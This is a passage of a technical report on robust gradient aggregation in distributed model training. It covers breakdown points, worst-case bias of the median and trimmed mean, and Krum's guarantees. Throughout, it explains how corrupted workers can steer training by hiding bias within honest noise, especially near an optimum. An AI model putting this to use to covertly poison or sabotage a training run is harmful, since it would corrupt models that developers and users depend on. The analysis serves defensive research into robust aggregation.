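# Robust aggregation with corrupted participants: why a high breakdown point does not stop attacks hidden in honest variance

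## Combining messages when some senders are corrupted

Robust aggregation means merging numbers from many senders into one result when some of the senders may be faulty or dishonest. Statisticians have long known this as the problem of outliers. It comes up in machine learning because large models train on many machines at once, and the system has to merge their results at every step. The system usually averages them, but a single bad machine can ruin an average. Since 2017, computer scientists have proposed many replacements, with proofs that the merged result stays within some distance of the right one however the bad machines behave. Attackers can still steer training under several of these rules by keeping their messages within the ordinary noise of honest messages.

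### Training with a server and n workers

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, which form a vector x with d entries. For a modern language model, d can be in the billions. The loss function F(x) measures how badly the model does on its data. The gradient g = ∇F(x) is the vector of the loss's slopes, one per parameter, and it points in the direction of fastest increase. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and takes a small step in the opposite direction.

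In the distributed version a server holds x, and n workers do the computing. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, describe the round that nearly all of this literature assumes. The server broadcasts x. Each worker draws some training examples, computes a gradient from them and sends it back. The server waits for all n messages v₁, …, vₙ, applies an aggregation rule A (a function that turns n vectors into one), and updates the model:

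x ← x − γ · A(v₁, …, vₙ)

The learning rate γ sets the length of the step. When every worker is honest, A is normally the mean.

The theory assumes a single server partly for convenience. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model trained over the internet without a central machine to merge contributions. Every participant downloaded the same selected contributions and computed the same average. Participants also sent the net result of thirty local training steps, rather than the single gradient a worker sends in the textbook setup. The mathematics still holds as long as everyone applies the same rule to the same messages.

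### Why honest workers disagree

A worker cannot afford to compute the gradient over all the data, so it uses a random handful of examples, a mini-batch. If the examples come independently from the same source as everyone else's, the worker's message is right on average: E[vᵢ] = g. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Any one message still misses, because another handful would have given another vector. The size of the miss is the noise variance,

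σ² = E‖vᵢ − g‖²,

the average squared distance between an honest message and the true gradient. Averaging more examples per batch shrinks it: the typical distance σ falls with the square root of the batch size. Averaging over workers helps in the same way. The honest mean, meaning the average of the n − f honest messages when f workers are corrupted, has variance σ²/(n − f) around g.

Papers define σ² differently. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) uses it for the total variance over all d coordinates, as above. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) uses it for the variance of a single coordinate, so the total is dσ². The difference is large in practice. With a million coordinates, a standard deviation of 0.001 in each gives a typical distance from the mean of 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. Below,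 σ² means the total unless stated otherwise.

This noise makes the problem hard. If honest workers all computed the exact gradient, their messages would be identical, and with an honest majority the server could take the vector that most workers sent. Giving several workers the same batch would also let the server compare their answers, but Blanchard and colleagues point out that this repeated work defeats the purpose of distributing the computation. So the server receives n different vectors, and it cannot conclude that a worker is corrupted just because its vector differs from the others.

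### Who the corrupted workers are

The literature calls a worker that may send anything *Byzantine*, after Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which some generals are traitors. "Corrupted" means the same thing and is easier to read. The worker need not be malicious. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data alongside attackers.

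Faulty hardware is a current source of corrupted messages, even inside a company's own data centre. Some faults produce a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, find that such faults can look like harmless numerical noise or can cause loss spikes and divergence. The size of an error is a poor guide to the damage it does. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some large deviations fade as training continues, while other errors bias later updates and cause lasting harm.

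Once strangers can join a training run, some may sabotage it deliberately. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, pretrained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, and counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Their system verifies the software package that each machine runs before admitting it. This check is meant to keep bad workers out, whereas a robust rule has to work even after one has got in.

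The standard threat model is a worst case in which f of the n workers, a fraction δ = f/n, are corrupted. They can send any vector, they can collude, and they know the aggregation rule and everything the honest workers send. The server is honest, and the honest workers follow the protocol. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) still uses essentially this model. A real attacker is unlikely to see every honest message, but a guarantee against one who does also covers weaker attackers and faults such as a broken memory chip.

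Xie and colleagues let the corrupted set change from round to round, whereas Karimireddy and colleagues keep it fixed, as we do here. This matters for any defence that uses a worker's past messages, since they are of little use if the corruption moves from worker to worker. Fixing the set also presumes that one attacker cannot sign up as many workers, which Karimireddy and colleagues would prevent by registering participants in advance.

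The other standing assumption is f < n/2. Suppose four workers send 1.0, 1.1, 1000 and 1000.1, and two of them are corrupted. The server receives the same list whether the honest pair sent the small numbers or the large ones, and no single output is close to both pairs. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, state the general result that no rule keeps its error within a fixed multiple of the honest spread unless f < n/2.

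### How the mean fails

Suppose five workers train a model with a single parameter. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the honest mean is 1.05. The fifth sends 1000, which raises the mean to 200.84 and makes the model's step almost two hundred times too long. The median, the middle value in sorted order, is 1.1.

A corrupted worker that knows the other messages can set the mean to any value it chooses, as well as make training diverge. To make the mean of five messages equal −1 when the other four sum to 4.2, it sends 5 × (−1) − 4.2 = −9.2, and the model then moves backwards at an ordinary speed. Blanchard and colleagues prove that one corrupted worker has this control over every rule that forms a weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, and can make the rule return any vector. Changing the weights does not help unless the server knows which worker's weight to set to zero.

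### Five rules that replace the mean

The *coordinate-wise median* applies the ordinary median to each parameter separately:

[A(v₁, …, vₙ)]ⱼ = median([v₁]ⱼ, …, [vₙ]ⱼ), for each coordinate j.

When a majority of senders are honest, the median in each coordinate lies within the range of the honest values. But the vector of these medians may not equal any message or any weighted average of the messages. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0).

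The *trimmed mean* also works coordinate by coordinate. It sorts the n values, discards the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest:

[A(v₁, …, vₙ)]ⱼ = (1/(n − 2f)) · (sum of the values that remain in coordinate j).

Any corrupted value that survives the trimming lies between two honest ones. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. In the five-worker example, the trimmed mean drops 0.9 and 1000 and returns 1.1. With more workers per attacker, it keeps more of the data than the median does, so it averages away more of the noise.

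The *geometric median* treats each message as a point in space and looks for the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

A(v₁, …, vₙ) = the u that minimises Σᵢ ‖u − vᵢ‖.

Squaring the distances in this formula would give the mean. Without the square, each message pulls on the output with the same force however far away it is, so a message of 1000 pulls no harder than a message of 2. On a single coordinate, the rule reduces to the ordinary median, which is again 1.1. Some papers call the rule RFA, for robust federated averaging.

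*Krum* returns one of the messages unchanged. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. They started from a simpler idea, picking the message with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, and found that two colluding workers defeat it. Add a sixth worker to the example, also corrupted, and let it send 200.84. That is exactly the mean of the six messages, the mean always minimises the sum of squared distances, and so the server picks 200.84. The far-away 1000 has dragged the centre to where its accomplice is waiting. Krum therefore ignores distant messages when it scores each candidate:

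s(i) = Σ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 messages vⱼ nearest to vᵢ,

A(v₁, …, vₙ) = the vᵢ with the smallest score.

A corrupted message can be selected only if it is close to honest ones, because there are too few corrupted messages to supply all the neighbours used in its score. In the original five-worker example, each score uses two neighbours. The messages 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.02, so the server chooses between them by worker number, while the message 1000 scores about two million. The original version needs 2f + 2 < n. A variant in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) uses n − f − 1 neighbours and tolerates any f < n/2, which is why the neighbour count differs between papers.

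*Multi-Krum* averages several good candidates, since Krum throws away the work of every worker but one:

A(v₁, …, vₙ) = (1/m) · (sum of the m messages with the smallest Krum scores).

Blanchard and colleagues originally proposed picking the m messages one at a time and recomputing the scores after each pick. The usual form now scores the messages once and averages the best m, and Bareilles and colleagues report that practitioners prefer it to Krum. With m = 4, this form returns 1.05 in the example, exactly the honest mean. The example makes all five rules look better than they are, because a corrupted value of 1000 is very easy to spot.

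### Finite, near, or pointing the right way

When a server uses one of these rules against a worst-case attacker, we can ask whether the output stays finite, whether it stays near the honest mean, and whether, averaged over the noise, it still points in the right direction. People easily confuse these questions, and researchers have called rules "robust" based on each of them. This report is about how the answers can differ.

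The least demanding requirement is that a rule's output stay bounded. Robust statistics measures this with the breakdown point, the smallest corrupted fraction that can push the output arbitrarily far. A single corrupted worker can do this to the mean, while the coordinate-wise median stays bounded until half the workers are corrupted. Karimireddy and colleagues complain that the classical field mostly asked for a bounded output without much concern for its quality. In the Covenant run, Lidin and colleagues similarly scaled contributions relative to their median length, so that no participant could dominate with an enormous one. Scaling limits the size of a contribution but not its direction. A separate validator in their system checked whether contributions lowered the loss on sample data.

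How close a rule can stay to the honest mean depends on how far apart the honest messages are. This spread can be measured by r, the radius of the smallest ball that contains every honest message. Cambus and colleagues construct a rule, valid for any f < n/2, whose output always lies within √2 · r of the ball's centre, and hence within about 2.4r of the honest mean. For the honest values 0.9 to 1.2, r is 0.15 and the output lies within about 0.36 of 1.05. If the honest values ran from −9 to 11, still with a mean near 1, the same theorem would allow an error of about 24. A stricter rule would always output a weighted average of the honest messages. No rule can guarantee this unless f < n/(d + 1), so a model with a million parameters would need more than a million workers to tolerate one corrupted worker.

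A small step of size γ changes the loss by about −γ⟨g, A⟩, so the loss falls when the output A points broadly the same way as the true gradient g. Xie and colleagues therefore require ⟨g, E[A]⟩ ≥ 0, where E[A] is the average output over the honest workers' noise for a given attack. The average matters because a single bad step is harmless and happens without any attacker. Over 10,000 rounds, uncorrected random errors of size 1 per round move the model by about 100, while a steady push of 0.1 per round moves it by 1000.

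A useless rule can still meet this minimum condition. Yin and colleagues mention a server that outputs zero whatever it receives, so no attacker can influence it, but it never learns anything. Blanchard and colleagues instead require the inner product to be strictly positive, in proportion to ‖g‖².

A guarantee of nearness does sometimes settle the direction. If the expected output lies within a distance r of g, then

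⟨g, E[A]⟩ ≥ (‖g‖ − r) · ‖g‖,

which is positive as long as r is smaller than ‖g‖. Take one parameter and r = 0.3. When the true gradient is 1, every permitted output lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and has the right sign. When the true gradient is 0.1, the permitted outputs run from −0.2 to 0.4, and an attacker who can hold the expected output at −0.2 makes the loss rise on average without ever breaking the guarantee. Successful training drives the gradient towards zero. The mini-batch noise, which determines r, generally does not go to zero with it.

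## Breakdown point and worst-case bias in robust statistics, 1964 to today

Statisticians studied how far a corrupted minority of the data can move an estimate long before anyone trained a model on many machines. They usually estimated a single number, which corresponds to a model with one parameter, and found exact answers for that case. Their measures include the breakdown point and the worst-case bias curve, which gives the largest possible error at each corrupted fraction below the breakdown point. The breakdown point is better known, but the curve bears more directly on whether an attacker can reverse the direction of a training step.

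### The breakdown point

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in his 1968 doctoral thesis and gave it in a slightly different form in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). He already had the influence function, which gives a linear approximation of how contamination changes an estimate. The approximation is only good for small contamination, so he wanted a number for how far to trust it. In *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Hampel, 2005), he recalls choosing the simplest idea that came to mind, the distance to the nearest point where the estimate can become infinite. His rule of thumb is that the approximation is very accurate up to a quarter of that distance and still usable a little beyond half of it.

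Hampel's definition is asymptotic, meaning that it deals with whole probability distributions, as if the server had infinitely many messages. Write T(P) for the output of a rule when the messages follow the distribution P. Then

ε*(T, P) = the smallest ε such that some distribution Q within distance ε of P makes |T(Q) − T(P)| arbitrarily large.

In 1983 David Donoho and Peter Huber gave a version for an actual list of n values:

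ε*(T; x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/n) · (the smallest k such that replacing k of the values can move T arbitrarily far).

Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, compare the finite-sample and asymptotic versions and work out the standard cases. Replacing one value with a number larger by M raises the mean by M/n. M has no limit, so the mean breaks down at 1/n in the finite-sample version and at 0 in the asymptotic one. The median of nine values is the fifth in order. If an attacker replaces four, at least one original value lies at or above the median and at least one at or below it, so the median stays within the original range. An attacker who replaces five can move the median without limit. In general, the median breaks down at ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down, and this tends to one half as n grows.

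Some papers define the breakdown point as the largest corrupted fraction that a rule tolerates, instead of the smallest that breaks it. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, use this convention, which gives the median of ten values a breakdown point of 0.4 instead of 0.5 and the mean 0 instead of 0.1. The difference between the two conventions disappears for large n. They also treat the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, which takes the median of all pairwise averages and has a breakdown point between those of the mean and the median. An average is clean only if both of its members are, so when a fraction δ of the values is corrupted, the rule needs (1 − δ)² to exceed one half, and it breaks down at about 29.3%.

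No shift-equivariant rule can have a breakdown point above one half. A rule is shift-equivariant if adding the same number to every message adds that number to the output. If five of ten values are raised by a huge M, the new list shares five values with the original list and five with the list in which all ten values are raised by M. The rule's outputs on the original and fully shifted lists differ by exactly M, so its output on the mixed list must be far from at least one of them. The limit doesn't apply to the server that always outputs zero, because it isn't shift-equivariant. That server never breaks down, so a rule can have a high breakdown point while ignoring every message.

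Neither definition accounts for the size of an error that stays finite. In the lecture slides *Robust statistics*, Loh (2023) calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion", partly because it does not depend on how the honest data are distributed.

### Huber's contamination model and the median's bias curve

In 1964 Huber proposed a simple model of bad data. Each observation comes from an assumed distribution F₀ with probability 1 − δ, and from an arbitrary distribution H with probability δ:

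F = (1 − δ) · F₀ + δ · H.

Here F₀ describes the honest messages, and the attacker chooses H. The number of corrupted messages now varies around δn, but with many workers the variation hardly matters. The worst-case bias curve, which statisticians call the maxbias curve, gives, for each δ, the largest distance between the rule's output under F and the honest mean g over all H. For the mean, this distance is infinite for any δ above zero.

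The median's curve takes only a few lines to derive when honest messages are normally distributed with mean g and standard deviation σ. (With a single parameter, the variance per coordinate and the total variance are the same.) To push the median up as far as possible, the attacker places every corrupted message above it. Everything below the median is then honest. Let g + b be the new median. The honest messages below it make up a share (1 − δ) · Φ(b/σ) of all messages, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The median is the point where this share reaches one half:

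(1 − δ) · Φ(b/σ) = 1/2, so b = σ · Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − δ))).

Suppose 100 of 1000 workers are corrupted and all send values above the honest ones. The median is about the 500th message from the bottom, which is now the 500th of the 900 honest messages. The output therefore sits at the honest messages' 55.6th percentile instead of their 50th.

| Corrupted fraction δ | Median's worst-case bias | Share of honest messages beyond that point |
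|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14σ | 44% |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 38% |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 29% |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 17% |
| 49% | 2.06σ | 2% |

The last column shows why the attack is hard to spot. The median depends only on which side of it each message lies, so the attacker gains nothing by sending 1000 instead of a value just above g + b. At 10% corruption, the attacker can send values a little over 0.14σ above g, and 44% of honest messages also lie more than 0.14σ above g.

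The bias can also reverse a training step when the gradient is smaller in magnitude than b. With σ = 1 and 10% of the workers corrupted, a true gradient of 0.1 can give an output of about −0.04. The attacker can shift every coordinate in the same round, so the problem grows with the number of parameters.

Hampel's straight line approximates the worst-case bias fairly well when corruption is low. For the median, its slope is 1.25σ, so it gives a bias of 0.125σ at 10% corruption, where the true value is 0.14σ. At 40% corruption it gives 0.50σ, about half the true value.

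These numbers are for an attacker who controls a set of workers fixed in advance. An attacker who sees all the messages before choosing which to replace can cause more bias, by deleting the lowest honest messages as well as adding high ones. *When does the Tukey Median work?* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) gives bounds for both kinds of corruption. For one normally distributed number, the breakdown point is one half under both, but the bound with replacement works out to σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + δ), or 0.25σ at 10% corruption and 0.52σ at 20%.

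### Why more workers do not help

The formula for b does not depend on the number of workers. For corrupted fractions below one fifth, *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the median's squared error as order σ²(1/n + δ²). The first term is ordinary noise, which averages away as n grows, but the second does not shrink. With 10% of workers corrupted, the typical error of the honest mean, σ/√(n − f), drops below the median's worst-case bias of 0.14σ once there are more than about 57 workers. With 1000 workers, the honest mean is typically off by 0.033σ, and the attacker can still move the median by about four times that.

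When some data are corrupted, a larger sample can narrow a confidence interval without removing the bias, so the interval contains the true value less often. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated Huber's compromise between the mean and the median. In this estimator, an observation's influence grows in proportion to its distance from the estimate, up to c standard deviations, and stays constant beyond that. They drew 10,000 normal samples of each size, set a fraction of the values to 4.0, and computed the usual 95% confidence interval with c = 1.345. At 10% contamination, the interval contained the true value 91% of the time with 20 observations, 67% with 100, and 39% with 200. At 20% contamination and 200 observations, it never contained the true value.

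With more observations, the interval narrows around a biased estimate. At 10% contamination, this estimator's worst-case bias is about 0.18σ, which is larger than the interval's half-width of 0.175σ at 200 observations.

Larger batches reduce σ, and the bias b shrinks in proportion. If the corrupted fraction and the number of examples the server can process per round are both fixed, fewer workers with larger batches give a smaller bias. Later definitions of robustness for distributed training include this proportionality to σ in the guarantee.

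### No shift-equivariant rule does better

For normal data, no shift-equivariant rule can remove the bias. Huber showed in 1964 that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of all such rules at every corrupted fraction, as Fraiman and colleagues recount.

The proof resembles the earlier example of two pairs of workers, where the server could not tell which pair was honest. Loh sketches it with two contaminated distributions, one whose honest part is centred at +b and one whose honest part is centred at −b, with b as in the formula above. The attacker can add corrupted messages to each so that the two mixtures become identical. The shared mixture is the larger of the two bell curves at every point, scaled by 1 − δ. The larger curve encloses an area of 2Φ(b/σ), and scaling makes that area exactly 1, so the result is a probability distribution. Any rule must return the same output for both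 mixtures, so it misses one of the two true centres by at least b. A shift-equivariant rule has the same worst-case bias wherever the true centre lies, so that bias is at least b. The median's worst-case bias is exactly b.

*CRIMED* (2023), a paper on learning from corrupted rewards, restates the result for any symmetric distribution with a single peak and notes that the bias remains even with infinite samples. The unavoidable bias depends on the honest noise, and normal noise is a favourable case. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) shows that, for small δ, the best achievable bias is proportional to δ for normal data, to δ√log(1/δ) for distributions whose tails are no heavier than normal ones, and to √δ when the only assumption is a finite variance. At 1% corruption √δ is 0.1, ten times δ. A server that knows only the variance of its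 workers' noise must therefore allow for much more damage than the table suggests.

### Equal breakdown points, different curves

Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, define the breakdown point as the value of δ at which the curve of worst-case bias goes to infinity. They attribute the neglect of this curve to the technical difficulty of deriving it. The median's curve steepens toward the end, but its value stays modest until δ is very close to one half. At 49.9% corruption, the median's worst-case bias is only 2.88σ.

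Other rules with the same breakdown point do far worse. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that the capped estimator breaks down at one half for any finite cap, and so do many relatives whose pull grows with distance up to a limit. The cap does matter for the bias. At the worst case each corrupted message pulls with full force c and the honest messages pull back, so the output settles at a shift of t standard deviations, where

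(1 − δ) · E[ψ(t + Z)] = δ · c.

Here Z is a standard normal variable, and ψ clips numbers to the range from −c to c. When c is large, ψ rarely changes a number, and the shift is close to δc/(1 − δ). The equation above, a form of one that Fraiman and colleagues use, gives the following worst-case biases.

| Corrupted fraction δ | Median | Capped estimator, c = 1.345 | Capped estimator, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
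| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.18σ | 1.11σ |
| 20% | 0.32σ | 0.42σ | 2.50σ |
| 30% | 0.57σ | 0.74σ | 4.29σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 1.25σ | 6.67σ |
| 49% | 2.06σ | 2.57σ | 10.01σ |
| Breakdown point | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A cap of 10 is extreme, but the breakdown point does not reflect that. At 10% corruption, this rule allows eight times the median's bias, and a cap of 100 would allow about eighty times.

Rules used in practice also differ in this way. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (Riani, Atkinson and Perrotta, 2014) compared five methods for fitting a line to data, all with an asymptotic breakdown point of 50%. One experiment generated 100 good points and 30 outliers, and moved the outliers gradually from far away to close by and out again. The five methods behaved alike when the outliers were far away but differed markedly as the two groups came together.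 The paper also describes earlier work on least trimmed squares, one of the five, which found that its bias was negligible when a cluster of outliers lay very close to the line or very far from it, and appreciable only in between. Breakdown points concern the far end of this range of distances, where the methods are hardest to tell apart.

### The threshold breakdown point

Most results about the curve concern idealised distributions and infinite samples. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, propose a measure for a particular list of values. They fix a deviation η that would matter in practice and ask how many values an attacker must change to cause it:

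BP_η = (1/n) · (the smallest m such that changing m of the values can move the output by at least η).

Consider the smallest fraction of values an attacker must change to shift an estimate by more than η. As η goes to infinity, this fraction becomes Donoho and Huber's breakdown point. If the number of changed values is instead fixed at m, the largest shift the attacker can cause is what Ke and Avella Medina call the m-sensitivity.

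The nine messages −0.9, −0.4, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.6 have a median of 0.3. An attacker can shift the median by at most 0.2 by changing one message, 0.5 by changing two, 0.8 by changing three and 1.3 by changing four. Changing five allows an unlimited shift, so the ordinary breakdown point is 5/9. But a server about to take a step needs the output to keep its sign, which requires a downward shift of less than 0.3. Replacing the two largest messages with very negative numbers lowers the median to −0.1, so the threshold breakdown point for η = 0.3 is 2/9.

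Work on data privacy had already used the general idea. Ke and Avella Medina add exact formulas for a broad family of estimators that includes the capped one, and prove that the m-sensitivity approaches the worst-case bias curve as the sample grows. They also give a resampling method for putting error bars on both quantities. In their simulations, samples with heavier tails tended to allow larger shifts at the same level of corruption, a difference that the ordinary breakdown point does not measure.

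One application of the method is a trial of whether calcium lowers blood pressure, with 10 men on calcium and 11 on a placebo. The original data do not show a significant difference at the 5% level. With the capped estimator, changing a single measurement is enough to make the difference significant, although the estimator breaks down only when half of the smaller group is corrupted. At the much stricter 0.1% level, changing one measurement is not enough.

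The measure has two limits for a training server. It covers one number at a time, and extending it to vectors is still future work. It also starts from the clean data, while the messages a server receives may already include corrupted ones. The server can use those messages to calculate how much further an attacker could move the output, but not how far it has already moved.

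## The first guarantees for distributed learning, 2017–2018

The classical results concern one estimate from one set of data, but a training server merges vectors thousands of times, and each output changes the model on which the workers compute their next messages. In 2017 Blanchard and colleagues proposed a standard of robustness for this setting that, unlike the breakdown point, constrains the direction of the expected output. Other groups soon bounded the distance between the trained model and the best one. All of these guarantees weaken or stop applying once the gradient is small compared with the noise in honest workers' messages, and measurements from 2019 showed that this can happen in the first hundred steps of training.

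### The two conditions of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience

The definition assumes n − f honest messages that come independently from one distribution with mean g, and f corrupted messages that may depend on the honest ones. A rule A is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0° and less than 90°, if it meets two conditions whichever workers are corrupted and whatever they send:

- Direction: ⟨g, E[A]⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0.
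- Moments: for p = 2, 3 and 4, the average of ‖A‖ᵖ is at most a fixed combination of the corresponding averages for honest messages.

The limit on the angle follows from the earlier point about distance. If the expected output lies within distance r of g, and r is less than ‖g‖, then the angle between them is at most α, where sin α = r/‖g‖.

The moment condition is needed because a good average direction does not guarantee convergence. Suppose the server takes the plain mean, and each round one corrupted worker sends either an enormous vector or its opposite, with equal probability. The two cancel in expectation, so the expected output is (n − 1)/n times g, which points the right way. But every actual step is enormous, so training diverges. The moment condition rules this out by limiting the size of the output relative to the size of honest messages.

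*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) extended the definition of Byzantine resilience to a harder threat model, in which the attacker can corrupt a different set of messages at each coordinate. Krum is not resilient in that model because it returns one message unchanged, and the attacker may have corrupted an entry in every message.

### Krum's theorem

Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum meets both conditions if 2f + 2 < n and

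η(n, f) · σ < ‖g‖,

where

η(n, f) = √( 2 · ( n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2) ) ).

The angle then satisfies sin α = η(n, f) · σ/‖g‖, where σ is the total noise. The original theorem has √d · σ in its place, with σ as the noise per coordinate. If the noise per coordinate is fixed, the requirement becomes harder to meet as the model grows. The factor η grows in proportion to √n when f is fixed, and to n when f is a fixed fraction of n.

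The proof bounds the distance between the expected output and g. This is easy if Krum picks an honest message, because the squared distance between two honest messages averages 2σ². The harder case is when Krum picks a corrupted message, whose score can be no higher than that of any honest message. An honest message's score counts its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and leaves out f + 1 other messages. At most f of those are corrupted, so at least one is honest, and it is at least as far away as any corrupted neighbour. Distances between honest messages therefore bound every honest score, and so the winning score too. Adding up the bounds gives a radius of η(n, f) · σ around g.

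To see what the precondition requires, take 18 workers with 5 corrupted, and the earlier example of a million parameters with a total noise of σ = 1. The factor is

η² = 2 × (13 + (5 × 11 + 25 × 12)/6) = 144.3, so η = 12.0.

The theorem places the expected output within 12.0 of the true gradient. How much that is worth depends on how long the gradient is.

| Length of the true gradient | sin α | Largest angle | Guaranteed inner product, as a share of ‖g‖² |
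|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 7° | 88% |
| 20 | 0.60 | 37° | 40% |
| 13 | 0.92 | 68° | 8% |
| 12 or less | – | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The guarantee no longer applies once the gradient's length falls to twelve times the typical error of a single honest message. At that point, a server that knew a particular worker was honest could use that worker's messages alone and almost always step in very nearly the right direction.

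Larger batches help, but to extend the guarantee in this example to gradients of length 1, every honest worker would need a batch 144 times as large. Each further halving of the gradient's length quadruples the required batch size. Adding noise to honest messages, for example to protect the privacy of the data, makes the requirement even harder to meet.

### Why the precondition fails near an optimum

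This early theory addressed the direction of the expected output through its direction condition. The theory's gap is in the precondition, because Krum's resilience depends on the gradient and the noise level, and both change during training.

For the loss F(x) = ½‖x‖², the gradient at x is x itself. With constant noise σ and the 18 workers above, Krum's theorem applies only while the model is more than 12σ from the optimum. Closer than that, its precondition fails, so the theorem gives no lower bound on the inner product, and Krum's expected output may point backwards.

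Blanchard and colleagues also proved a convergence theorem, in which the length of the gradient tends to zero. It assumes learning rates that shrink, though slowly enough that their sum is infinite, and a loss that slopes upward steadily far from the origin. It also assumes that

η(n, f) · σ(x) ≤ ‖∇F(x)‖ · sin α

at every model x. At an optimum the right-hand side is zero, so the honest noise there would have to be zero as well. This can happen if the model fits every training example perfectly, since every mini-batch then gives a zero gradient. Otherwise the assumption contradicts the conclusion.

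According to the 2017 paper, its theorem means that the model reaches a basin where ‖g‖ ≤ η(n, f) · σ, and inside this region the corrupted workers "may take advantage of the noise" to bias the server's choice. The 2019 attacks exploited this weakness. Shrinking the learning rate does not fix it, because the step sizes still sum to infinity and a bias that keeps the same direction adds up.

A failed precondition does not prove that an attacker can reverse a step, and much of the factor 12 in the example comes from the proof being loose. The proof adds up the errors of all the messages that Krum might have selected, although Krum selects only one. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller factor was possible. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slightly adapted Krum and shows that its squared distance from the honest mean is at most 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the honest variance.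 The honest mean equals g on average, so for 18 workers with 5 corrupted the expected output is within about 3.1σ of g instead of 12σ. The difference grows with the number of workers. With 180 workers and 50 corrupted, the 2017 factor is 93 and the newer one is still 3.1.

Any guarantee for Krum must require the gradient to be longer than some positive multiple of σ, because Krum is shift-equivariant. By Huber's argument, a shift-equivariant rule that estimates the mean of a one-dimensional normal distribution has a worst-case bias of at least 0.5σ when 28% of workers are corrupted, even if the number of workers is unlimited.

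The theorem also assumes that all honest messages come from the same distribution. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) still lists this as a limit of the resilience results for Krum and for Bulyan, a later rule designed for models with many parameters.

### Error rates for the median and the trimmed mean

In Krum's theory each worker draws fresh examples in every round and the supply never ends. Yin and colleagues analysed a different setting, in which each worker holds s examples, drawn once, and uses all of them in every round. The honest noise then has a standard deviation in proportion to 1/√s, and it does not average out over rounds because the data never change. What they bound is the distance between the trained model and the best possible one. For a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola in every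 direction, the distances are of the following order, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on d:

- coordinate-wise median: δ/√s + 1/√(ns) + 1/s
- trimmed mean: δ/√s + 1/√(ns)

The term 1/√(ns) is the usual error from ns examples. The term δ/√s is the error caused by the attack. It is the worst-case bias from the previous section, the corrupted fraction times the noise of one worker, and adding workers does not reduce it. Yin and colleagues prove that for strongly convex losses no algorithm can achieve a lower error than δ/√s + 1/√(ns), up to logarithmic factors, so the trimmed mean is optimal in this sense. The median achieves the same rate when s is at least of order n.

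The median's extra term, 1/s, remains even without an attacker. If the gradients of single examples have a lopsided distribution, their median differs from their mean. Averaging over s examples makes a worker's message closer to normally distributed, which shrinks the difference but does not remove it. The median's guarantee therefore assumes that the gradient of a single example has bounded variance and that each coordinate has bounded skewness, a measure of lopsidedness. The trimmed mean's guarantee assumes that the gradient values are sub-exponential, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in an exponential distribution, or rarer.

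*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) restates these results as a high-probability bound Δ on the distance between each merged gradient and the true gradient. For fixed noise per coordinate, the attacker's part of Δ is of order δ√d/√s for the median and δd/√s for the trimmed mean, so the error also grows here with the number of parameters d.

This form shows how a model can end up close to the best one while the attacker still controls the direction of some steps. Strong convexity means that at a distance D from the best model, the gradient has length at least λD for some constant λ. While λD is larger than Δ, any output within Δ of the gradient has a positive inner product with it, so small steps reduce the loss. Once D falls below Δ/λ, the gradient can be shorter than Δ, and then an output that points the wrong way can satisfy the bound.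 The theorem only guarantees that the model comes near the optimum, so it still holds if an attacker keeps the model from getting any closer.

The neural networks people train in practice have non-convex losses. Yin and colleagues also prove rates for smooth non-convex losses, but they claim optimality only for strongly convex ones.

### The geometric median of means

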